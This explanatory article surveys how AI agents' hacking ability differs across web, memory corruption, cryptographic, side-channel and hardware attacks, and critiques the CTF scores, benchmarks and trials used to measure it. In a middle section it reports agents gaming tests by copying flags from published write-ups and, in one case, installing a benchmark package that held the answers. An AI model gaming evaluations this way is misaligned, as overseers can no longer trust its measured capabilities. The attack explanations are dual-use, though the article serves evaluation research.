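# How AI hacking ability differs across web, memory corruption, cryptographic, side-channel and hardware attacks

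## The five kinds of attack and how AI skill at them is tested

Hacking means making a computer system do something its owner has not allowed, such as showing a customer's records to a stranger. Professional hackers tend to specialise, so someone who is good at breaking into websites may know little about ciphers or hardware. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of this work with little human help, and their skill also varies by type of attack. Their public successes in 2025 came mostly from web applications, while in 2026 they improved quickly on flaws in computer memory and on parts of cryptography. How much these differences mean depends on what each kind of attack requires and how researchers test for it.

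### Five kinds of attack

A web application flaw is an error in how a website or web service handles requests, identities or data. Suppose a customer looking at her electricity bill online changes one digit of the account number in the address bar and sees a neighbour's bill. The site checked that she had logged in but not that the bill was hers. This flaw is called broken access control, and it ranks first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). OWASP, a non-profit foundation, bases the ranking largely on test data from more than 2.8 million applications. Injection ranks fifth. In an injection attack, text that a visitor typed into a form runs as a command in the site's database or as a script in another visitor's browser.

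Memory corruption is a flaw that lets input overwrite or misuse a program's memory. It is common in software written in C and C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer. For example, a photo viewer sets aside a block of memory for each picture it opens. If a doctored file contains more data than the block can hold and the program copies it all anyway, the excess overwrites whatever is next to the block. This is a buffer overflow. It can corrupt data, expose secrets, crash the program or allow unauthorised code to run, according to the *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) also lists "use after free", another kind of memory corruption, in which a program keeps using a block of memory it has already given back.

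Cryptographic attacks target the mathematics and procedures that keep data secret or prove who sent it. For example, a thief might record the radio signals between a car and its key fob, work out the secret key from them, and build a copy of the fob. This may be possible because the fob's cipher is weak or because the manufacturer used a sound cipher badly.

A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use, sound, light or other physical effects of a computation. For example, a door keypad might check a code digit by digit and beep at the first wrong one. A code that starts correctly takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who times the beeps precisely can learn the digits one at a time. The glossary entry *side channel* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers both a program's observable behaviour, such as its running time, and hardware effects, such as changes in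 power consumption.

Hardware attacks target the physical device. For example, someone who buys a second-hand smart lock can open the case and read the stored keys from its memory chip without finding a flaw in the lock's app or cipher. In fault injection, an important technique, the attacker physically disturbs a chip, for example through its power supply, to cause a useful error such as skipping a password check. Side-channel attacks on the same device are less intrusive. Tampere University's course page *Side-channel and fault attacks (advanced)* stresses that the attacker observes the device without disturbing its normal operation, so the device usually gives no sign of an attack.

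### Where the kinds are easy to confuse

Finding a flaw is different from exploiting it. An exploit is input or code that turns a flaw into an effect the attacker wants. In the electricity bill example, the two steps are nearly the same, because the request that reveals the flaw also delivers the neighbour's data. In the photo viewer example, exploiting the flaw takes much more work. A file that crashes the program proves that the flaw exists, but the attacker still has to arrange the surplus data so that the program does something useful to them instead of stopping. They also have to get past defences such as the "canaries" that CISA recommends, which raise an alert when an overflow occurs, so not every flaw found in this kind of software gives an attacker a way in.

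The word "cryptography" covers even more varied work. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing and Specter, 2021) studied the vulnerabilities of eight widely used cryptographic libraries, which other programs use for encryption. Memory safety errors made up 37.2% of them and cryptographic issues 27.2%. An AI system that finds a buffer overflow in such a library has shown skill at memory corruption, not cryptanalysis, which means finding weaknesses in the algorithm itself. Maintainers can repair a coding error by updating one library, whereas a weakness in an algorithm affects every program that implements it correctly. Misuse falls between the two, as when a developer takes a sound algorithm but repeats a number that should be used only once.

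Side-channel attacks can be grouped by how the attacker takes measurements. *A Survey of Side-Channel Attacks in Context of Cache* (2023) describes traditional power measurement as requiring expertise, dedicated equipment and extended physical access. However, many processors now contain power meters that software can sometimes read. *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023) showed that an ordinary program could use this route to extract encryption keys from more privileged software on the same machine. Both methods rely on the same physical effect, but an AI system can run such a program unaided, whereas it needs a person to attach a probe.

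The table splits cryptography and side channels along these lines. The delays in the last column are rough and vary with the target, but they matter especially for AI because the systems being tested work by trial and error.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker must be able to reach | What counts as success | How quickly a failed attempt shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application flaws | The site or service over a network, sometimes with an ordinary user account | Reading or changing other people's data, or acting as another user | Usually within seconds, in the server's reply |
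| Memory corruption | A way to feed the program input, and preferably a copy to study | A useful effect, such as leaked memory or the attacker's code running; a crash alone proves only the flaw | Seconds to minutes on a private copy; less clearly on a remote machine |
| Cryptography: coding errors and misuse | The code or protocol, plus encrypted data or a service that answers queries | A recovered message or key, or a forged signature | Often quickly, since a wrong key yields gibberish |
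| Cryptography: cryptanalysis | The published algorithm | A method that beats the best known attack, often first on a reduced-round cipher (a version weakened for research by repeating its basic step fewer times) | Sometimes quickly on a small version; otherwise after long mathematical checking |
| Side channels measured by software | The ability to run code on the target's machine, or to time its replies | A recovered key or other secret | Slowly, after many noisy measurements |
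| Side channels measured with instruments | The device, or a place close to it, and measuring equipment | A recovered key or other secret | Slowly; a bad set-up and a well-protected chip can look alike |
| Hardware and physical access | The device in hand, often with the case open | Extracted software or keys, or a check that the chip skips | Anything from seconds to days; a failed attempt may destroy the device |

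### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs tools and reads their output in a loop until it finishes a task. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan and Vízner, 2026) describes a typical setup. The agent controls a computer that runs Kali, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools, and is connected to the target by a private network. The agent types commands and reads the results, with optional web search, while the test software records every step.

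The loop matters because first guesses are often wrong. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) notes that early models could not operate a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect its memory. A harness connects the model to such tools, so the agent can read an error message and revise its attempt. A model can take in only so many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so on long tasks the harness may also replace the earlier part of the record with a summary.

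Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. A low score on memory corruption may therefore come from the model reasoning poorly about memory or from the harness lacking a working debugger.

### Four sources of evidence

Most measurements come from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which finding a hidden string, the flag, proves that a prepared security challenge was solved. *Capture the Flags* (2026) gives an easy example called Dynastic. The participant receives a scrambled message and the code that scrambled it. The code moves each letter along the alphabet by as many places as the letter's position in the message, so moving the letters back reveals the flag.

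CTFs are easy to repeat and score, and their challenges fall into categories. *Cybench* (2024), a widely used collection of 40 challenges, has 16 in cryptography, 8 in web security, 6 in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), 4 in forensics, 4 miscellaneous and 2 in "pwn", players' slang for taking control of a program or system, often through memory corruption. These categories match the five kinds of attack only loosely. *Cybench* defines its cryptography tasks as finding misuse or faulty implementation, not cryptanalysis of established ciphers, and it has no category for side channels or hardware.

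A captured flag also doesn't show how the agent got it. The agent may have carried out the intended exploit, remembered a published solution or stumbled on a shortcut. For this reason, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines the records of 1,435 attempts. Unlike a real target, a CTF challenge is also built to be solvable, so the agent knows there is something to find.

Bug bounties remove that assurance. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting real flaws in an organisation's systems, and the best reports concern zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software. When the organisation accepts a report, its own staff have confirmed that the flaw matters to them. Outsiders usually cannot calculate an agent's success rate, because unless its operator publishes the figures, they cannot tell how many targets it tried, how many false reports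 it produced or how many of those a human removed before submission. The programme's rules also limit which systems participants may probe, so a shortage of reports on some kind of attack can reflect those rules rather than a lack of skill.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. Benchmarks built from real flaws let researchers count failures as well as successes on tasks of realistic size. The builders take flaws that maintainers have already repaired, restore the old version of the software, and ask the agent for an input that triggers the flaw or for a full exploit. A validator, an automatic check that a claimed flaw or exploit really works, runs the result. It may also run it on the repaired version, because an input that affects only the old version very probably depends on the flaw in question. However, old flaws have public descriptions and repairs, which a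 model may have seen in training. Builders also need flaws that they can reproduce automatically, which favours software over chips, and some of these benchmarks give full marks for a crash alone.

All of these tests mostly cover single steps. Real intrusions usually follow an attack path, a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the attacker to reach the goal. A cyber range is a simulated network where agents can attempt such a sequence safely. One example is The Last Ones, a range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores it by 32 milestones, so an agent that stalls halfway still earns partial credit. Ranges test planning and persistence in a way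 that short challenges cannot. They are poor at measuring each kind of attack separately, because an agent that fails at an early web flaw never reaches the later steps, and because a single range is only one network. Ranges also have no one watching for intruders unless the designers add defenders.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that an organisation cannot tell from a high CTF score in reverse engineering which defence to buy, a criticism that applies widely. The Google DeepMind team proposes asking which stages of a real attack AI would make cheaper, which requires evidence about whole attacks as well as isolated skills.

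### Attempts and budgets

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore run each task several times and often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If an agent has made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

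The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, drawn from the *n* without replacement, are all failures. Take ten attempts with two successes. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to draw five attempts, of which 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 78%. The more obvious method treats the observed 20% as the true success rate and subtracts the chance of five failures in a row from 1, which gives 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this method underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark's overall pass@k is the average across its tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the attempts must be independent and *n* must be reasonably large compared with *k*.

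A stricter measure, pass^k, gives the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance of passing all three trials. Its chance of passing at least one is above 98%. An attacker who practises on a private copy of a program needs only one success and loses little by failing, so the chance of at least one success matters most. Where each failure may set off an alarm or ruin a chip, the success rate on the first attempt is the better guide. Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analyse, the agents learned whether they had completed the task, which a real target may not reveal.

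Testers also limit how long each attempt may last, most commonly with a token budget. Others cap the number of turns, the time or the money spent. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the token budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task for one set of trend estimates, while McFadyen and colleagues use data from runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 CTF tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

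A tester can use 50 million tokens on one long run or on twenty runs of 2.5 million. The long run leaves room to explore and recover from mistakes, while the short ones give more fresh starts. If success is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. In an illustration from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. AISI wants testers to publish their limits. It also recommends measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. The measure comes from Irregular, a company that also tests models on cyber tasks. An identical token budget runs out first on the tasks that would take a human longest, so a category full of long tasks can look harder for AI than it is.

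## How far scores by category can be trusted

If an agent scores 20% on a benchmark's web challenges and 10% on its cryptography challenges, it may be better at attacking websites than at breaking encryption, or the web challenges may just have been easier. Researchers have published several tables of such scores, and they rank the categories differently even when the challenges come from the same collection. Part of the confusion is that "uneven" can refer to three different measurements.

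### Three meanings of "uneven"

Nearly every benchmark reports a raw success rate, which is the share of a category's tasks that the agent solves. This rate depends on which tasks were picked as well as on the agent's skill, since nobody makes sure that a benchmark's web challenges are as hard as its cryptography challenges.

The success rate at equal human difficulty compares categories on tasks that people find equally hard, so a category doesn't score lower just because it contains more hard tasks. Difficulty is usually measured by the time a skilled person needs. If an agent solves 80% of the web tasks that take an expert an hour, but only 50% of the cryptography tasks that take as long, it is weaker at cryptography.

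The gap to the best humans is the success rate of the best human team minus the agent's, on the same tasks and under the same rules. It matters most to organisations that elite hackers already attack, because a small gap means AI could add many more attackers of that standard. The gap can also be small in a category where everyone does badly.

The same results can rank the categories differently depending on the measure. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in each of three categories. Some tasks take an expert about an hour, and the rest take about a day.

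| Category | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved | Raw success rate | Best human team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 60 of 80 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 62% | 98% | 36 points |
| Memory corruption | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Cryptography | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42% | 92% | 50 points |

The agent's raw success rate is highest on web tasks and lowest on cryptography. At equal difficulty the order reverses, and the agent does best at cryptography on both short and long tasks. Its raw cryptography rate is low only because four-fifths of those tasks are long. The agent comes closest to the best human team in memory corruption, but that team includes an excellent cryptographer, which makes it harder to match in cryptography.

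In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran an agent called CTFAgent on the challenges from picoCTF 2024, a contest with nearly 7,000 teams. It solved 3 of 7 web challenges, 2 of 6 in cryptography and 2 of 7 in reverse engineering, so web had the highest raw rate of the three. Compared with human teams that had exactly the same total score, however, CTFAgent earned more points in cryptography and reverse engineering, and fewer in web and miscellaneous challenges, even though it solved 7 of the 8 miscellaneous ones. It solved only 1 of 9 binary exploitation ("pwn") challenges but still roughly matched those teams in that category.

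This comparison partly accounts for difficulty, because the human teams faced the same challenges. But the agent and the teams were matched on total score, so if the agent leads in one category, it must trail in another. The result therefore shows the agent's relative strengths and weaknesses across categories, not its overall skill. The matched teams ranked about a quarter of the way down the table, so the comparison also does not measure the gap between the agent and the best teams.

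Comparisons with the best humans rarely separate the categories. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have placed 22nd of 161 in a 2025 contest between human and AI teams if it had not started 32 minutes late. Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about its first 17 minutes. The ranking combines every category and also depends on speed, and Claude was fast partly because several copies of it worked on different challenges at once.

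### Conflicting scores from one collection

Three of the more detailed breakdowns draw on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of about 200 challenges from contests between 2017 and 2023. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 of them. Each model ran in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three attempts per challenge. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI could do by the time the paper appeared.

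In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) made a smaller benchmark, CTFTiny, from 50 of the collection's challenges. They used D-CIPHER and allowed one attempt per challenge. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most, 38. Ji and colleagues ran CTFAgent on the full collection with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, also with one attempt per challenge.

| Category | Average of six older set-ups, 180 challenges | Claude Sonnet 4, CTFTiny | CTFAgent, full collection |
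|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 26.67% | 5 of 6 (83%) | 16.67% |
| Reverse engineering | 18.44% | 13 of 16 (81%) | 11.76% |
| Web | 17.78% | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0% |
| Binary exploitation | 10.78% | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7.89% |
| Cryptography | 10.33% | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3.77% |
| Forensics | 4.76% | 1 of 2 (50%) | 20% |

Web ranks third in the first column, first in the second and last in the third. Forensics ranks last in the first two columns and first in the third. Reverse engineering is the steadiest, ranking above both cryptography and binary exploitation in all three. None of the columns has a category for side-channel or hardware attacks, so they can't be used to rank those.

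The order of the categories also changes with the harness, even within a single study. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 23% in reverse engineering and 20% in web with the EnIGMA harness, but 15% in reverse engineering and 27% in web with D-CIPHER.

### Few tasks and selective choices

Many of these percentages rest on a handful of challenges. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 13 of CTFTiny's 16 reverse engineering challenges, or 81%. If those 16 were a random sample from a much larger pool, its success rate on the whole pool could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, it runs between the two values of

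$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p$ = 0.8125 and $n$ = 16, the centre is about 75% and the interval extends about 18 points either way, from 57% to 93%. For cryptography (9 of 12) it runs from 47% to 91%, and for binary exploitation (7 of 11) from 35% to 85%. Even the perfect web score is compatible with a true rate of 44%, because it rests on three challenges. Intervals that overlap this much cannot establish an order. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only one of the same three web challenges, which put web at the bottom of its list.

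Lee and colleagues used a larger set of 180 challenges, but only 15 were in web and 14 in forensics, so one extra web solve raises a set-up's web score by almost seven percentage points. Averaging six set-ups reduces the effect of any one agent's luck, but all six faced the same 15 web challenges, so the average still depends on which challenges were chosen.

Chance also affects whether an attempt succeeds. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated one attack scenario 100 times per agent, with success rates from 25% to 85% depending on the model. When a category has only three tasks, each attempted once, luck barely averages out.

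Scores can also depend on how a benchmark's challenges were chosen. Shao and colleagues wanted CTFTiny's challenges to be neither trivial nor hopeless, so they counted how many of 12 earlier agent set-ups had solved each one. GPT-4.1 in D-CIPHER solved 40% of CTFTiny in single attempts. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the same model in the same harness solved only 14% of the 180 challenges, with three attempts at each. Other settings may have differed too, but the choice of challenges is the most likely cause of the gap.

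Scores rose more in some categories than in others. GPT-4.1's score rose from 9% on the larger set to 36% on CTFTiny in binary exploitation, and from 15% to 38% in reverse engineering, so the lead for reverse engineering shrank from 6 percentage points to 2. Choosing tasks by how often earlier agents solved them makes an overall test informative and inexpensive to run. But it also removes part of the difference between categories, because a category that agents find hard loses many of its hardest tasks.

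### Harnesses and budgets

Lee and colleagues classified 2,866 failed attempts and found that about 30% had stalled for technical reasons, such as the agent opening a text editor and never returning to the command line. In binary exploitation, agents often waited for a reply that the target program never sent. In cryptography they wrote search programs with no stopping point, and in forensics they got stuck scanning very large files. These three categories scored lowest in the study. A better harness can interrupt a frozen program, as a person would after a minute or two, so the scores probably understate the models' skill in all three.

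Ji and colleagues measured the harness's contribution by removing parts of it. They used InterCode-CTF, an easier set of 100 challenges, on which the full CTFAgent solved 73. One part looks up relevant techniques in a database built from published solutions. Without it, the agent solved 6 of the 19 cryptography challenges instead of 11. Another part provides interactive tools, including a live connection to the target and a better decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code. Without those tools, the agent solved only one fewer cryptography challenge, but its binary exploitation solves fell from 2 of 4 to none. The same model can therefore produce different category rankings in different harnesses.

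The missing tools may also explain part of CTFAgent's weak web results at picoCTF. Ji and colleagues attribute those results to its inability to operate graphical programs such as Burp Suite, which professionals use to inspect and change web traffic. That was a limit of one harness in 2025, so it doesn't show that language models are especially weak at web attacks.

Spending limits have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues stopped each attempt at about $3, and 45% of the failed attempts reached that limit. The share was higher for EnIGMA (58%) than for D-CIPHER (34%) because EnIGMA tended to explore for longer.

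Price can also determine which models are tested. Al-Kaswan and Vízner tested ten models, excluding any that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The best completed only 35% of the intermediate steps on ten simulated machines, but this result applies only to cheaper models. Most of the challenges also combined several skills, so the scores, like those from cyber ranges, are weak evidence of ability in any one category.

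### Remembered and copied answers

Contest players often publish write-ups, step-by-step accounts of how they solved a challenge. These can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. *Reveree* (2026), a benchmark of 88 reverse engineering challenges, warns that the solve rate then measures both ability and recall. An agent with web access can also cheat by finding the write-up during the test, though testers can at least see this in the records.

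Lee and colleagues tested the cheating problem by adding web search to D-CIPHER. Its success rate on the NYU challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The records contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers.

To test for contamination, the researchers told the agent to use only its own reasoning and ignore anything it remembered about the challenge. Average success across two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weaker evidence, since nobody can check whether a model followed the instruction, which may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge. In a better test, the researchers entered the agents in five live contests in July and August 2025, when the challenges were new and had no write-ups. Average success was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the old challenges.

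Contamination may not explain the whole drop. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks these contests, suggest that the live events were somewhat harder on average. The three models finished in the same order on old and new challenges, which suggests that contamination had inflated their scores to a similar extent. The study reports category scores only for the old challenges, so it is unclear whether contamination inflated every category equally. If players write up web challenges more often than forensics challenges, for example, web scores will be inflated more.

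To exclude copied flags, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* counts a solve as genuine only if the agent demonstrated the exploit and then got the flag from the target. An agent could still meet this criterion by carrying out an exploit from memory.

### Measuring difficulty by human time

METR, which tests AI systems, developed a method for placing tasks on a common scale of human difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), several people make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in all. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one slow attempt from dominating. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, so a task that many people fail can look shorter than it is.

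Agents then attempt the same tasks, and researchers fit a curve that shows how success falls as human time rises. A common form is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Fitting a separate curve for each kind of attack would show how the agent's success differs between categories on tasks that take people equally long. For example, an agent might have a horizon of four hours in web and one hour in cryptography, and this difference would not depend on how many long tasks each category contained.

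Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, has applied the method to hacking with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, reached a horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens per task.

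Raising the token budget to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A gain of that size would take about ten months at the recent pace of improvement, so comparing two categories under different token limits could easily suggest a difference in ability that doesn't exist.

These headline horizons combine all kinds of attack, so they show rapid progress overall but not in which categories it happened. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the tasks came from seven public benchmarks, including NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, so contamination is also possible.

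The human times also need care. An earlier version of the project found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Discussing that work in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) accepted that it had relied heavily on the fastest team's time in each contest. A typical expert would take longer, so these times understated both the length of the tasks and the AI's horizon. Peters (2025) also noted, in *extending cyber task horizons*, that each agent had made only one attempt per task. If cryptography tasks are scored against the fastest team's time and web tasks against an ordinary expert's, a comparison will understate the AI's horizon in cryptography relative to web.

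AISI, which assigns an expert completion time to each of its own cyber tasks, warns that time horizons predict AI performance only roughly. AI fails at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. This is direct evidence that AI's skills are uneven across tasks that are equally difficult for people, but it doesn't show which kinds of attack cause the mismatch.

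### Private challenges and newer models

Another way to deal with contamination is to keep the tasks secret. Irregular employs experts to write self-contained challenges, called Atomic Tasks, that test skills such as cryptographic analysis, binary exploitation and network protocol analysis. It keeps the design of these tasks private and tries to avoid overlap with public challenges.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports steady progress on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On hard tasks, the average success rate stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. These tasks may require the agent to combine several flaws, work out an undocumented protocol, or analyse an unfamiliar cryptographic design. From early 2024 to November 2025, the best scores on the public *Cybench* benchmark rose from 10% to 82%. Because Irregular's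 tasks are private, its results make it less likely that memorised solutions explain the rise on *Cybench*.

Irregular's scores are less useful for comparing kinds of attack. Irregular averages the scores of the strongest models available at each date, and the harnesses changed along with the models. It attributes the gains to better reasoning, training data and harnesses, without separating their effects. The published curves group tasks by difficulty, and many hard tasks need more than one kind of skill. Because the tasks are secret, outsiders also can't check whether the hard tasks in one field are as hard as those in another.

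Irregular adds that success on a well-defined task doesn't carry over fully to a real network. In late 2025 the models could write correct commands and suggest sensible next steps, but they often lost track of the network or kept following a failed plan. An agent could therefore score well in every category and still fail at an attack that combined them.

For newer models, testers have tended to publish results by difficulty. With up to 50 million tokens allowed per attempt, AISI found that Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex is a partial exception. It reports scores of 86% for network security, 72% for vulnerability research and exploitation, and 53% for evasion (avoiding detection). The tasks are private and the model is fairly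 recent, but the categories follow stages of an attack more than the five kinds of attack. "Vulnerability research and exploitation", for example, could include both website and memory flaws.

### A randomised trial with people

RAND, an American research organisation, instead measured how much AI helps a person (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, it recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "uplift" is the difference in success between this group and the half who worked without AI.

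The tasks covered three domains: network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the main results are reported for three complete attack chains and by participants' skill level, rather than by domain. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most estimated effects were not statistically significant.

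A trial of this size can easily miss a useful effect. If two groups of 40 people each have a success rate of around 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about plus or minus 22 percentage points. Splitting the participants further by kind of attack would make the estimates even less certain. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. A model with the necessary skill could therefore show low uplift in some domain because of its safeguards, or because participants had difficulty using its advice.

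The results were also soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the same challenges with the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a harness that lets Claude run commands itself. With simple instructions and occasional human help when a program froze, the agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and could only consult a chatbot. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the follow-up does not show which mattered more.

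Once an agent solves all of those tasks, every category scores 100% and the results no longer show real differences in skill. Sperisen and colleagues suggest that CTFs may be near this point and recommend tests with active defenders. They also saw one model save time by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so testers who want to compare models or categories need to reset the machines between attempts.

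### Evidence from live contests

Live contests offer new challenges every week, often with hundreds of human teams for comparison. Macaulay and colleagues at the University of Warwick studied these contests during the 2025–26 season. They drew on published benchmarks, observations of contests in cryptography, web and binary exploitation, their own experience as players, and public discussions among players. They also interviewed three people: a national-team-level cryptography player, another experienced competitor, and an organiser who designs challenges.

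This approach can reveal differences within a category that a percentage doesn't show, such as which kinds of web challenge AI teams solve first. Like bug bounties, it cannot give outsiders reliable success rates, and teams don't always disclose their use of AI. The researchers acknowledge that their interview sample is small and self-selected, that one participant had seen an outline of their argument beforehand, and that the abilities they describe change quickly.

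The Warwick researchers also argue that the benchmarks support what they saw in live play, but the benchmarks are less consistent than that. They read them as showing that models without a harness do well in cryptography and forensics and worse in binary exploitation. But Lee and colleagues' agents had their two lowest averages in cryptography and forensics, and the earlier NYU results that Ji and colleagues use as a baseline put cryptography at 0%, below binary exploitation at about 5%. The Warwick study is therefore most useful for its accounts of particular challenges that AI solved or failed to solve, which other researchers can check against the contest records.

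## Web application flaws

AI's first widely reported success against real targets came on the web. In June 2025 XBOW, a company that sells automated security tests, announced that its AI system had taken first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where organisations run bug bounties. The system seems to have found some kinds of web application flaw far more often than others, although its ranking made websites look like AI's strongest field.

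### What goes wrong

The electricity company whose website revealed a neighbour's bill might also have a search box that is open to injection. When the database runs the injected text, the attack is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. In command injection, the server's operating system runs the text instead.

Cross-site scripting is injection that runs in another visitor's browser because the site copied someone's text into a page without making it harmless. For example, a script in a message to a company's support desk could run with the access of whichever employee opens it. The script may stay on the site and run for everyone who views the page ("stored"), or arrive through a link the victim must follow ("reflected"). *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) traces these flaws to poorly checked input that reaches a sensitive function.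 Path traversal, in which a visitor accesses files outside the shared folder, has the same cause.

In server-side request forgery, the attacker gets the site's server to send a request. Suppose customers can add a profile picture by giving its web address. If the server fetches any address it receives, the attacker can give it the address of an internal machine that outsiders can't reach, and the server may return that machine's reply.

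An attacker can exploit broken access control, the flaw that exposed the neighbour's bill, with ordinary input. When changing a record's number is enough to reach someone else's record, security researchers call the flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

A business-logic error is a mistake in the rules of the service. For example, an electricity company might credit £20 to any customer who refers a friend, and one customer refers herself every month from a new account. Each request is valid and the program runs as written, so a tester has to know what the offer is for to see the problem. A race condition is a timing error. For example, two requests might arrive almost together and both spend the same £20.

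### How an agent tests a live site

An agent testing a live site usually starts with only what a visitor can see. It lists the pages and inputs, logs in if it has an account, and guesses how one input might be vulnerable. Then it sends a request, reads the reply and tries a variation. *AWE* (2026) describes a system with a separate agent for each class of flaw. Its agent for insecure direct object references (IDOR) logs in and compares which records it can open, looking for any the site should have refused.

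Many replies look promising and mean nothing. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explained why with the arithmetic of medical tests. Suppose an agent judges 10,000 places on a site, only one of which has a flaw, and that 99% of its judgements are right, whether or not a flaw is there. The chance that a place it flags really has a flaw is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 1\%$$

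The agent raises about a hundred false alarms for each real flaw it finds. Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, found that asking a language model whether a flaw was real still produced very many false positives, so XBOW asked its agents for evidence that non-AI code could check.

For cross-site scripting, the agent submits a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that the injected script runs on the target's own site.

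To test whether an agent could read private files or a database, XBOW planted a random string there, much like the flag in a CTF. The agent was very unlikely to guess the string, so producing it proved that the flaw was real. Planting a string requires access to the target that a bounty hunter doesn't have, so on other people's sites XBOW used rougher checks for file reading, SQL injection and server-side request forgery. These checks let through more false positives.

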